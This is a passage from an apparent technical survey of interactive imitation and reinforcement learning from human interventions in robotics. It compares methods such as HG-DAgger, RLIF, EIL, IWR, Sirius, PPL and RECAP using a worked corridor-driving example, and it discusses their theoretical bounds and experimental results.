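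In their experiments, Luo and colleagues used a relative version of this rule. The overseer usually intervened when the learner's action was worth less than about 97% of the overseer's own. A person applying this rule would need very fine judgment to notice a shortfall of a few percent in the long-term value of a single action.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Luo and colleagues also bound how far a policy trained this way can fall short of the best possible one. Let V_opt, V_ref, V_exp and V_learner be the expected discounted rewards, on the true task, of the best policy, the reference policy, the overseer's policy and the learned policy. Their bound for RLIF is

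V_opt − V_learner ≤ min(V_opt − V_ref, V_opt − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ).

For DAgger they give

V_opt − V_learner ≤ V_opt − V_exp + δε/(1 − γ).

In the DAgger bound, ε is how often the learner's action differs from the overseer's in the states the learner visits. In the RLIF bound, ε is the larger of that rate and how often the learner's action differs from the reference policy's.

Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the reference 95 and the overseer 80, with δ = 0.2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5 in both bounds. The last term of each bound is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 10, so RLIF's shortfall is at most 5 + 10 = 15 and DAgger's is at most 20 + 10 = 30. RLIF's bound is lower because RLIF can benefit from the overseer's judgment, which is better than the actions DAgger depends on.

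The last term comes from adding up small losses. A policy that avoids interventions as well as possible is at most δ worse than the reference policy at any step, and it is worse only on the fraction ε of steps where the two differ. With γ = 0.99, the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the total loss is at most 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10.

Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under their assumptions. But their DAgger bound, like their RLIF bound, describes a policy that maximizes the intervention reward, not one trained by copying. The only difference is that the DAgger bound has no separate reference policy, so it shows what the learner loses when the overseer judges no better than they act.

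The result for RLIF depends on several assumptions. The reinforcement learning algorithm must find a policy that minimizes interventions. In every state, the overseer must be more likely to intervene on a bad action than on an acceptable one, so β must be above 0.5. The overseer must also have no reason to intervene on the reference policy or on their own policy.

The assumption about the overseer's policy limits how bad the overseer can be. In the example, none of the overseer's actions can be more than 0.2 worse than the reference action, so over 100 discounted steps the overseer can be at most 20 points worse. To allow for an overseer who is 80 points worse, δ would have to be at least 0.8. With ε still at 0.5, the last term would rise from 10 to 40. The guarantee therefore weakens as the overseer gets worse, although poor overseers are the main reason for using RLIF.

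The proof and the simulations also model the overseer differently. In the proof, the overseer compares the learner's action with the reference policy's, while the simulated overseer compares it with their own. In the simulations, a learner that copied a terrible overseer exactly would therefore trigger no more interventions than a perfect driver would. The theorem does not explain how a learner could become excellent under such an overseer, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

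### Results with weak overseers

Luo and colleagues first tried RLIF on a six-by-six grid, where they could compute values exactly. The learned values differed from the true ones, but the policy followed the right path from start to goal. They then used three harder simulated tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand (Pen) and making two different legged robots move forward (Walker and Hopper). The Pen scores are success rates. For Walker and Hopper, a score of 100 matches a reference expert, and some policies score higher.

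| Task | Overseer's level | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Pen | 40% | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| Pen | 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walker | 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walker | 70% | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| Walker | 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
| Hopper | 40% | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 |
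| Hopper | 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

RLIF with value-based timing depends much less on the overseer's skill than HG-DAgger does. On Hopper with the 15% overseer, RLIF scored 108.0 and HG-DAgger 25.2. Behavioural cloning alone scored 64.8, and HG-DAgger did worse than that with both of the weaker overseers. The poor corrections seem to have undone some of what HG-DAgger had learned from the initial demonstrations.

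Copying the overseer scored slightly higher in one comparison. When the 110% overseer on Walker took over at random for 85% of the steps, HG-DAgger scored 112.7 and RLIF scored 109.0. If an excellent overseer controls most of the steps, there is little to gain from interpreting their disapproval.

The learner with a 15% overseer also had demonstrations from good experts. Luo and colleagues started RLIF with 50 demonstration runs each for Pen and Hopper and 10 for Walker, and every step in those runs had a reward of 0, the best available. The comparison with HG-DAgger is still fair because HG-DAgger trained on the same demonstrations, but the result does not show that a learner can master Hopper from a poor overseer's disapproval alone.

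### How much the timing contributes

If the decision to intervene is what teaches the learner, random interventions should teach it very little. On Pen, random timing reduced RLIF's average from 77.8 to 35.1, below cloning's 54.1. Timing seems to matter a great deal there, and badly placed penalties seem to do harm. But on Hopper, random timing still averaged 90.9, compared with 108.5 for value-based timing and 64.8 for cloning, so most of the Hopper score does not depend on the overseer knowing when to intervene.

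A likely reason is that random penalties still fall only on the learner's actions, because nobody takes over from the overseer. The overseer's actions and the initial demonstrations keep a reward of 0. The learner can therefore do better by acting more like the overseer or the demonstrators, even though the penalties don't indicate which of its own actions were bad.

The Walker results fit this explanation well. With random timing, overseers at 110%, 70% and 20% produced learners that scored 106.5, 75.6 and 19.1, about the overseers' own levels, as one would expect from copying. With value-based timing, learners scored about 100 or more with all three overseers. Hopper doesn't follow this pattern, since the 40% overseer produced a better learner than the 110% overseer. The 50 expert demonstrations may account for some of Hopper's high scores, but Pen also had 50 and did badly.

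Random timing also made the outcome less reliable. With the 15% overseer on Hopper, random timing scored 75.1 ± 29.0, compared with 108.0 ± 0.6 for value-based timing. Even these comparisons do not isolate timing completely, because the two kinds of overseer also differ in how much they drive. Luo and colleagues considered random overseers who controlled 30%, 50% or 85% of the steps, whereas a value-based overseer intervenes less as the learner improves.

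In a cleaner test on Walker, Luo and colleagues changed only the quality of the overseer's judgment by taking Q_ref from experts of different levels. With a 20% overseer, the learner scored 33.6 using judgments from a 10% expert, 66.8 using those from a 60% expert, and 102.9 using those from a 110% expert. With the 110% expert's judgments, replacing the 20% overseer with a 110% overseer raised the score only from 102.9 to 109.0.

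The strongest evidence for the argument that began with the safety driver is that, on Walker, good judgment made up for very poor corrections. RLIF depends on that judgment, since a learner supervised by someone with poor judgment did badly. The experiment paired clumsy corrections with near-perfect judgment by design, but whether real people combine the two is an empirical question.

### Results with people

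Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to use camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, which is hard to write a reward function for. When the operator took over by touching a 3D mouse, the computer gave the previous transition a reward of −1. Training started from five imperfect demonstrations.

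The robot reached a 100% success rate on the peg task after six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets and computation, and 95% on the cloth task after seven rounds. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The peg result shows that one skilled operator's interventions could train a useful policy quickly without a hand-written reward. It doesn't establish near-perfect reliability, because a robot with a true success rate of 86% would pass all 20 trials about 5% of the time.

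Teegavarapu and colleagues obtained much less encouraging results. They first tested whether a rule based on the value of the learner's current action, like the one in Luo and colleagues' simulations, could predict when people intervene. Its predicted interventions were correct 11.4% of the time, compared with 8.4% for random guesses made at the rate people actually intervened. The rule caught 44.9% of the real interventions, but it flagged about a third of all steps to do so.

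This is more a problem for the simulations than for the algorithm. RLIF doesn't use the rule to learn, and it could still work if people intervene for some other reason that reflects bad driving. But the scores above 100 in the benchmark table come from simulated overseers whose rule describes real people poorly.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then had four people supervise RLIF and other methods on two simulated tasks, with 8,000 training steps on one and 12,000 on the other. RLIF failed to learn either task in that many steps, while HG-DAgger made some progress despite the poor corrections. A reinforcement learning method that used the task's own reward, with the human interventions as extra data, also failed. Slow learning may therefore explain RLIF's failure better than a misleading signal from the overseers.

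The budget alone doesn't explain why Luo and colleagues' robot succeeded. The robot acted ten times per second, so its 20 minutes on the peg task included at most 12,000 steps. The tasks also differed, and Luo and colleagues relied on an expert user, whose interventions may have followed the robot's mistakes more closely than the four participants' interventions did.

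## Interventions as demonstration and judgment together

HG-DAgger trains the learner to copy ten steps of the corridor log and discards the other fifty. RLIF trains on all sixty, but its reward does not make the learner drive as the overseer did. A learner could instead copy the correction and also treat the overseer's timing as a judgment of its own driving.

The case for treating interventions as both demonstrations and judgments is that each provides information the other lacks. The correction shows the car how to get back to the middle, and the takeover shows that it should not have left. Steps where the overseer did not intervene add weak evidence of approval, and a log usually contains many of them at no extra work for the overseer.

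Spencer and colleagues also argue that a learner would have to ask the expert about every state to find the best action in each one. A learner that only has to be good enough needs to know the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable driving, and an overseer provides examples from both sides of it by intervening at some times and not at others.

### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). EIL assumes that the overseer has in mind a "good enough" region G, a set of state-action pairs. While the learner stays in G, the overseer doesn't intervene, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the learner leaves G, the overseer takes over and brings it back. Because G contains pairs and not just states, holding the wheel straight can be good enough when the car points down the corridor but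 not when it points at the wall.

The learner's aim is to minimize

(share of its time spent outside G) + λ × (share of correction steps on which it would act differently from the overseer).

The number λ sets the weight of copying relative to staying in G. Spencer and colleagues used λ = 1.

Since nobody writes G down, EIL estimates it by labelling the log. The overseer's steps are steps to copy. The learner's last few steps before a takeover, the blame window, are bad. All its other steps are good enough. EIL treats a takeover as the end of the learner's run, so the corridor log counts as two runs: steps 1 to 40 followed by a correction, and steps 51 to 60 with no takeover. With a blame window of 15 steps, the labels are as follows:

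- Steps 1 to 25 and 51 to 60 are good enough.
- Steps 26 to 40 are bad.
- Steps 41 to 50 are steps to copy.

The window happens to suit this invented episode because the drift began at about step 25. With a 5-step window, steps 26 to 35 would count as good even though the car was already drifting, and with a 30-step window, steps 11 to 25 would count as bad even though the car was still in the middle.

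Unlike RLIF, this method requires the designer to choose the window. Spencer and colleagues based theirs on how their car planned. Each action was a planned movement lasting 15 steps, so by the time the car reached a bad state, it had typically been planning to go there for the previous 15 steps. They considered this more important than the overseer's reaction time, which was usually much shorter.

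A step can also be labelled both bad and worth copying. At step 41 the car is still twenty centimetres from the wall, where it should not be, but steering left is the best action there. EIL therefore lets the designer give both labels to the first part of a correction. Spencer and colleagues did not use this option for their skilled driver.

### From labels to costs

EIL learns a function Q(s, a) that gives a cost to each action in each state, and the car takes the cheapest action. Each label becomes a constraint on Q, where B is a fixed threshold:

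- For a good-enough step, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- For a bad step, Q(s, a) > B.
- For a step to copy, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

A step can be both bad and worth copying, because the overseer's action can have a Q value above B and still have the lowest Q value of any available action. Q here is a score that only has to satisfy the constraints, whereas in reinforcement learning it is an expected sum over later steps. Spencer and colleagues set B to 0 because it matters only whether a Q value is above or below the threshold.

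Training could try to minimize the number of broken constraints, but a small change to Q usually leaves that number the same, so the count gives little indication of which way to adjust. EIL uses hinge losses instead, which are zero when a constraint holds and grow with the size of the violation:

- For a good-enough step, the loss is max(0, Q(s, a) − B).
- For a bad step, it is max(0, B − Q(s, a)).
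- For a step to copy, it is the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over the other actions a′.

Suppose the current Q gives these costs at three steps of the log, with B = 0.

| Step | Label | Current costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | good enough | straight 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 30 | bad | straight −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 45 | copy "left" | left 0.5, straight 0.3, right 0.9 | 0.2 |

With λ = 1, the three steps add 0.8 to the total. Training lowers the cost of going straight at step 10, raises it at step 30, and lowers the cost of going left relative to going straight at step 45. The label at step 30 doesn't indicate which action would have been better, so the car has to infer that from how Q generalizes, for example from having learned that actions leading towards the wall have a high cost.

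The rounds of driving and retraining on all the data so far work as in DAgger.

### What the theorem guarantees

The proof uses the same repeated game as DAgger's. Let ε_N be the average loss over N rounds of the best single Q chosen in hindsight, and let γ_N be the learner's average regret. The theorem is that at least one Q in the sequence has an expected loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it reaches when it drives. If the best fixed Q has a loss of 0.05 and the regret is 0.02, one of the learned policies has a loss of at most 0.07. For strongly convex losses, the regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

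Unlike HG-DAgger's guarantee, EIL's covers the states in which the learner drives. It also holds without the copying term. A learner supervised only by emergency stops would have no corrections to copy, but EIL could still label the steps before each stop and find a policy that stays on the right side of the threshold nearly as well as the best available policy.

However, the theorem bounds the loss on the labels, so its usefulness depends on the labels being correct. The proof also requires convex losses, as DAgger's does. Spencer and colleagues' main experiments meet this requirement by using a linear Q.

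The losses as written are also zero on every step if Q equals B for every action in every state, but such a Q can't help the car choose between actions. Its loss is zero even if the overseer tolerates a drift in half the episodes and stops the same drift in the other half, although no Q can satisfy both sets of constraints. Low loss therefore doesn't by itself guarantee consistent labels or little time outside G. A margin, such as requiring Q to be at least B + 0.1 on bad steps, would rule out this solution and make contradictory labels raise the loss.

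### Driving experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At each step, the car chose one of 64 short planned movements and carried out only the first part before choosing again. Q was a weighted sum of a few features: whether the movement crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, and how far it stayed from obstacles and from the intended path. EIL therefore had to learn only a few weights, which helps explain why a few hundred steps could be enough. Every method started from the same very bad weights and one demonstration, and practised on either a straight hallway or a sharp right turn.

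In simulation, EIL needed fewer expert actions and fewer total steps than behavioural cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger to reach a given quality of driving in both places. The test favoured EIL because the simulated overseer scored actions with the same kind of function as the learner and intervened exactly when the score crossed a threshold, as EIL assumes.

A person supervised the real car on the sharp turn. The first two columns below show how many steps each method needed to avoid collisions consistently, and the last two describe the final policies after 24 rounds of 70 steps.

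| Driver | Expert steps | Total steps | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

EIL needed about 40% more expert steps than HG-DAgger and twice as many steps overall, but its final jerkiness was only 18% above the human driver's. Spencer and colleagues think its driving is smooth because EIL treats the smooth stretches of the learner's own driving as good and the swerves that precede a takeover as bad. The cloned policy was the smoothest of all but never learned to avoid collisions, so smoothness isn't enough on its own.

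Spencer and colleagues describe the result as a clear boost from the overseer's implicit feedback. *Learning from Interventions*, the earlier conference version by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, draws a narrower conclusion from the same numbers, that learning only from recoveries can harm performance. That conclusion fits the table better, because HG-DAgger did better on every measure except smoothness. The experiment also covers only one corner and one overseer, who had trained to intervene at about the same level of danger each time.

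### Overactive, passive and inconsistent overseers

Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the overseer intervened with the simulated car. An overactive overseer used more expert steps and kept the learner out of the varied situations from which it would have learned faster. A very passive one rarely intervened, and the learner failed to improve. An overseer between these two produced the best results.

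Both extremes cause problems, perhaps because they produce misleading labels. If the corridor overseer had taken over at step 27, a 15-step window would have marked steps 12 to 26 as bad, although the car was in the middle for nearly all of them. If the overseer had never taken over, EIL would have marked the whole drift as good enough, even after the car reached the wall.

In another experiment, the learner steered a simulated racing car from a small image, and the overseer was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking states. EIL and HG-DAgger learned fastest at first but then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice overseer might affect training in the same way. The judgments EIL infers from interventions can't be the only cause, because HG-DAgger doesn't use them and also stopped improving, and an inconsistent overseer gives inconsistent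 corrections too.

### Intervention Weighted Regression

EIL needs to compare alternative actions, which is simple when there are 64 of them but harder for a robot arm that can move by any amount in any direction. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simpler method for arms, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which copies every step in the log, including the learner's own, but gives more weight to the corrections.

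The rule is to draw half of each training batch from the overseer's steps and half from all other steps. This is the same as giving each correction step a weight of

α = (number of other steps) / (number of correction steps).

For the corridor log, α = 50/10 = 5, so each correction step is five times as likely to enter a batch as each learner step. Each random draw has a 5% chance of picking a particular correction step and a 1% chance of picking a particular learner step. The ten corrections together are therefore as likely to be drawn as the other fifty steps together.

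Mandlekar and colleagues developed this rule for tasks with bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of movements works, such as threading a rod through a ring. They expect people to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and to return control once it is through. If so, the timing of takeovers shows where precise actions matter most.

Copying the learner's own steps keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour, so it continues to reach the states for which corrections exist. If training discards those steps, the next policy may behave quite differently and make new mistakes in states where nobody has corrected it.

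Mandlekar and colleagues also explain this mathematically, with the overseer and the training program taking turns improving the same objective. The overseer changes the recorded data to increase its expected log reward, with a penalty for moving far from what the learner would do alone. The training program then fits the policy to those data. This explains why copying a mixture could improve a policy, but the derivation does not imply the equal split, which is a practical choice that worked well.

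They tested IWR on a simulated arm, which people controlled over the internet by moving a smartphone. Training began with 30 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of interventions. Each round added about a third as many human-controlled steps as the demonstrations contained. One person supervised the threading task and three supervised a task with a coffee machine. The table gives average success rates.

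| Method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| The same amount of human data, as full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, without reweighting | 74.7% | – |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Keeping the learner's steps without reweighting them did no better than HG-DAgger, so the reweighting seems to matter. To check whether IWR had simply collected better data, Mandlekar and colleagues trained it on the data gathered with HG-DAgger. It still reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee. Each figure averages the best saved policies from three training runs, so all the methods may look somewhat better than they would in practice.

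IWR's main weakness is that it gives each step of the drift the same weight as any other step of the learner's driving. The drift, steps 26 to 40, makes up 15 of the 50 learner steps. Those 50 steps share half of the total training weight, so the drift receives 15% of the total. The learner therefore copies the behaviour that caused the takeover, although less strongly than it copies the correction.

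### Sirius

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, introduced Sirius, which does not train the robot to copy the steps leading up to an intervention. They treat a takeover as a sign that the person no longer trusted the robot, and weight each step by how much the person seems to have trusted the robot at that point. The data have four classes: demonstrations, corrections, pre-intervention steps, and the robot's other steps. Each step in a class gets the weight P\*/P, where P is the class's share of the data and P\* is its intended share of training.

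Liu and colleagues set P\* to one half for corrections and zero for pre-intervention steps. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other steps take what remains. For the corridor log alone, with no demonstrations and a 15-step window:

- The 10 corrections make up 1/6 of the log and should make up 1/2, so each has a weight of 3.
- The 15 steps from 26 to 40 have a weight of 0.
- The other 35 steps make up 7/12 and should make up 1/2, so each has a weight of about 0.86.

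On the same scale, IWR gives each correction 3 and every other step 0.6, including the drift.

Sirius and EIL both used 15 steps, but for different reasons. In Sirius, Liu and colleagues estimated that their operator took about two seconds to react, or about 15 robot actions. EIL penalizes what the learner did during those steps, whereas Sirius ignores it. Sirius therefore doesn't train the learner to repeat the drift, but it doesn't directly train the learner to avoid it either, so the learner may still drift if its demonstrations or other steps lead that way.

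Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real-robot tasks, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four. They report improvements of 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots over the best earlier methods. The real-robot results come from one training run per method and 32 trials of the selected policy, with a single operator for each task, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In simulation, performance fell when they removed the special treatment of any one class of steps, which supports separating pre-intervention steps from the robot's other steps.

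Liu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the same data, with rewards of 1 for success, 0.25 for correction steps and −0.25 for pre-intervention steps, but it did worse than Sirius. They think the algorithm struggled to learn values because every recorded episode eventually succeeded, with human help where necessary. Data from a well-supervised robot may therefore suit weighted copying better than learning values, since the overseer prevents the failures that would show which states are dangerous.

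To save memory, Liu and colleagues limited the data to 500 episodes, down from more than 3,000 for one task and 1,600 for the other. The best strategy was to delete the episodes with the fewest interventions first. Policies trained on the remaining episodes did as well as or better than policies trained on all of them, and learned twice as fast. This complicates the claim that every step without an intervention is worth keeping, since episodes without a takeover seem to add little once a robot has plenty of them. But the remaining episodes still contained many steps without an intervention, so the result doesn't show that those steps are useless.

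*ARMADA* (2025) uses Sirius as a baseline for a system that combines automatic failure detection with human control. Over three evaluation rounds, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 points with Sirius, though ARMADA began with more intervention and so had more room to improve. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) presents the successor to Sirius, which also uses intervention labels to train anomaly predictors. The overseer's judgments therefore help decide both when the robot needs supervision and how it should act.

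### Preferences over states that the learner never reached

A takeover can also serve as a comparison, indicating that the person's action is better than the learner's in that state. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends this comparison to states the learner would soon have reached. Its method, PPL, shows the overseer where the car will go over the next ten steps if it keeps its current action. The overseer takes over if that path looks dangerous.

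At each step of the takeover, PPL does the following:

1. It stores the state and the person's action for ordinary copying.
2. It asks the policy what it would have done in that state.
3. It predicts the next L states the car would reach if it repeated that action.
4. For the current state and each of the L predicted ones, it records that the person's action is better than the learner's.

Suppose that at step 41 the overseer steers left while the policy would go straight, and L = 4. In the predicted states, the car gets closer and closer to the wall. PPL records that left is better than straight in all of these states, although the car never reaches them. Over the ten correction steps, this gives 50 comparisons in addition to the ten actions to copy. PPL stores nothing while the learner drives. Its judgments about the learner come from predicted steps after the takeover, whereas those in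 EIL and Sirius come from real steps before it.

For each comparison between a better action a⁺ and a worse action a⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a small constant. With β = 0.1, a policy that gives left a probability of 0.2 and straight 0.8 has a loss of 0.765. If the probabilities are reversed, the loss falls to 0.626. The total loss adds this term to the usual one for copying the person's actions.

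The choice of L involves a trade-off. A longer horizon covers more of the dangerous states that the learner might visit. But it also assumes that the action that was right at step 41 would still be right several steps later, when the car might need a sharper turn. Cai and colleagues express this in a bound on how much worse the learner can be than the person:

O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist).

Here ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how far the comparisons differ from those the person would make, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the data differ from those the learner visits. A larger L tends to lower δ_dist and raise δ_pref. In the driving simulator, L = 4 worked best. The full bound also contains a term depending on β that remains when all three errors are zero, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner will match the person exactly.

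In that simulator, PPL reached a success rate of 76% after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control. The best competing method reached 46%, IWR reached 23%, and the human drivers succeeded 95% of the time. Five students took part in the human experiments.

A test with a simulated expert provides more direct evidence for combining the two signals.

| Training signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
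| Copying and comparisons | 81% |
| Copying only | 42% |
| Comparisons only | 4% |
| Comparisons with the learner's action replaced by a random one | 38% |

The comparisons nearly doubled the success rate when added to copying but were almost useless alone. They also had to involve the action that the learner would actually have taken. A simple physical model of the car predicted its path almost as well as the full simulator, giving a 78% success rate. Cai and colleagues assume that the overseer always knows and performs the best correction, and they have not tested PPL on a real robot.

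EIL also did badly in their driving experiments, succeeding in only 1% of drives after training with people and 11% after training with the simulated expert. On two simulated arm tasks, it reached 53% and 25%, close to IWR's 51% and 29%. The driving task used continuous steering and acceleration and a state of 259 numbers, while the car in the original EIL experiments had only 64 possible movements and a few features. This difference may explain part of the failure, but the arm tasks also had continuous actions. The original results don't show that EIL works well in larger driving problems.

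### Judging steps by progress

Another way to judge the learner's steps is by whether they brought the task closer to completion. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence does this for a large vision-language-action model. The method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. People label the outcome of each attempt, and a separate network learns from all the data to predict how many steps remain until success.

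An action's advantage is its actual progress minus the expected progress. Suppose the car's task is to reach the end of the corridor, and at step 25 the network predicts 35 more steps. Five steps of good driving should reduce this to 30, for an advantage of 0. If the car instead heads for the wall and the prediction rises to 45, that is 15 more steps than expected, so the advantage is −15.

RECAP trains the policy on both good and bad actions, with an extra input that indicates whether the advantage was high. The policy learns both kinds of action, and at run time the input is set to select the good kind. Bad actions can therefore contribute to training without the robot having to repeat them.

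RECAP doesn't need a blame window, because it can detect a mistake from a drop in predicted progress. But a network trained on many supervised episodes in which the overseer rescues the car may underestimate how dangerous it is to be near the wall without an overseer. In the corridor log, for example, the recorded time from step 40 to the end is 20 steps, exactly what it would have been if nothing had gone wrong, because the overseer rescued the car.

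Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the human corrections contributed.

### The same log under seven methods

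The table shows the result of applying each method to the corridor log, with a 15-step window for methods that need one. The weights for IWR and Sirius average 1 over the log.

| Method | Steps 1–25 | Steps 26–40 | Steps 41–50 | Steps 51–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | discard | discard | copy | discard |
| RLIF | reward 0 | reward −1 at step 40, otherwise 0 | reward 0 | reward 0 |
| EIL | cost at most B | cost above B | make the overseer's action cheapest | cost at most B |
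| IWR | copy, weight 0.6 | copy, weight 0.6 | copy, weight 3 | copy, weight 0.6 |
| Sirius | copy, weight 0.86 | ignore, weight 0 | copy, weight 3 | copy, weight 0.86 |
| PPL | not used | not used | copy, and prefer to the learner's action in 50 real or predicted states | not used |
| RECAP | train with a mark for estimated advantage | train with a mark for estimated advantage | use as examples of how to fix mistakes | train with a mark for estimated advantage |

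The methods differ most in how they treat the drift. At step 30, IWR copies the learner's action, Sirius ignores it, and EIL penalizes it. EIL and Sirius can treat this step differently from step 20 only because the designer has assumed that trouble starts 15 steps before a takeover. The same 15 steps are assumed whether the overseer noticed the drift late or noticed it early and waited.

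## Interventions as evidence of what the overseer wants and expects

The corridor overseer may have delayed taking over for several reasons, and the learner should draw a different conclusion from each. An overseer who saw the drift at step 30 may not mind a car that is off-centre, may have expected it to steer back, or may have found taking over a nuisance. If the overseer only looked up at step 38, their inaction before then is almost no evidence about the driving.

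In the fourth reading of interventions, the learner tries to infer why the person intervened. That decision depends on what the person wants, what they expect the machine to do next, and how much effort intervening takes. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, even though the robot moves the same way. A learner that only labels the movement as good or bad misses the reason for this difference. If it instead infers that the person wants to avoid broken glass, it can also take care around a glass vase, even if nobody has ever intervened to protect one.

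### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a general scheme for this kind of inference. The designer first specifies the set of options C that the person was choosing from, including the ones they passed over. The designer then specifies a grounding function ψ, which turns each option into a path for the robot. This is necessary because the reward r applies to paths, while the person may only have pressed a button. The probability that the person chooses option c is

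P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best.

A person deciding whether to switch a robot off chooses between two paths. "Off" stands for the path so far followed by standing still until the end, and "do nothing" stands for the path the robot was about to follow. Suppose standing still has a reward of 0 and carrying on has a reward of −2. The person switches the robot off with probability 0.88 if β = 1, but only 0.55 if β = 0.1. The learner sees the button press and infers which rewards would have made it likely. An emergency stop therefore gives the learner a comparison between two whole paths, although it contains no correct action to copy.

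When a person pushes a robot arm, the set of options is larger and includes every push they could have given at that moment. The grounding function bends the robot's planned path smoothly so that it passes through the point to which the push moved the arm. In a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown. A takeover in the corridor can fit the same scheme, where the person's options are to leave the car alone or to drive it in any of the possible ways.

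Jeon and colleagues add that the type of feedback is itself a choice, so someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it implies that stopping was more appropriate. People also tend to punish a robot for doing worse than they expected, so their scheme treats a punishment as a preference for the path the person had expected.

### One takeover and one non-takeover

Suppose the learner considers two goals the corridor overseer might have. One is to keep the car in the middle, and the other is only to keep it from touching a wall. The learner starts by giving each a 50% probability.

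At step 35, the car is off-centre but still some way from the wall. If the overseer wants the car in the middle, leaving it alone is 3 points worse than taking over. If they only want to avoid contact, the two options are equally good. The basic formula has no term for effort, so we subtract a penalty for it from the reward for taking over. With a penalty of 1 and β = 1, an overseer who wants the car in the middle takes over with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, and one who only wants to avoid contact does so with probability 1/(1 + e¹) = 0.27.

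By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after the overseer's choice is proportional to its probability before the choice times how likely the choice is under that goal. After a takeover, the probability that the overseer wants the middle is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. If the overseer does nothing, it is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.73), or about 14%. The table compares this with a case in which taking over has a penalty of 4.

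| Cost of taking over | Chance of takeover, wants the middle | Chance of takeover, wants no contact | Belief in "middle" after a takeover | Belief in "middle" after no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 77% | 14% |
| 4 | 27% | 2% | 94% | 43% |

Inaction is strong evidence that the overseer doesn't mind the drift if taking over is easy. When taking over requires a lot of effort, even an overseer who wants the middle would usually put up with the drift, so inaction is only weak evidence. A takeover is then stronger evidence that the overseer does mind, since hardly anyone would make that effort without a reason.

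The overseer's expectations have a similar effect. Suppose taking over again carries a penalty of 1 point, but an overseer who wants the middle thinks there is an 80% chance that the car will correct itself in time to avoid any loss. The expected loss from leaving it alone is then 0.6 points instead of 3, and inaction lowers the belief in "middle" only to 45%.

The takeover comes at step 41, twenty centimetres from the wall, where an overseer with either goal has good reason to act. If leaving the car alone would lose 6 points under both goals, a takeover is equally likely under both, and the belief about the goal doesn't change. In this log, most of the information about the overseer's goal comes from how long they waited.

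Counting that information is difficult. Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the pieces are independent once the reward is known. With a cost of 4, ten steps of inaction like the one at step 35 would lower the belief in "middle" from 50% to about 5%. But an overseer who decides to wait and see makes a single decision that covers all ten steps. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) raises a similar problem for pushes on robot arms. Earlier methods treat each push as separate, although a person may need several connected pushes to convey what they want.

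### MILE

MILE (model-based intervention learning) applies this idea to takeovers without using a predefined list of goals. It assumes that overseers must decide whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next action, so they rely on a prediction of that action, called a mental model. They intervene if the action they prefer seems sufficiently better than the predicted one.

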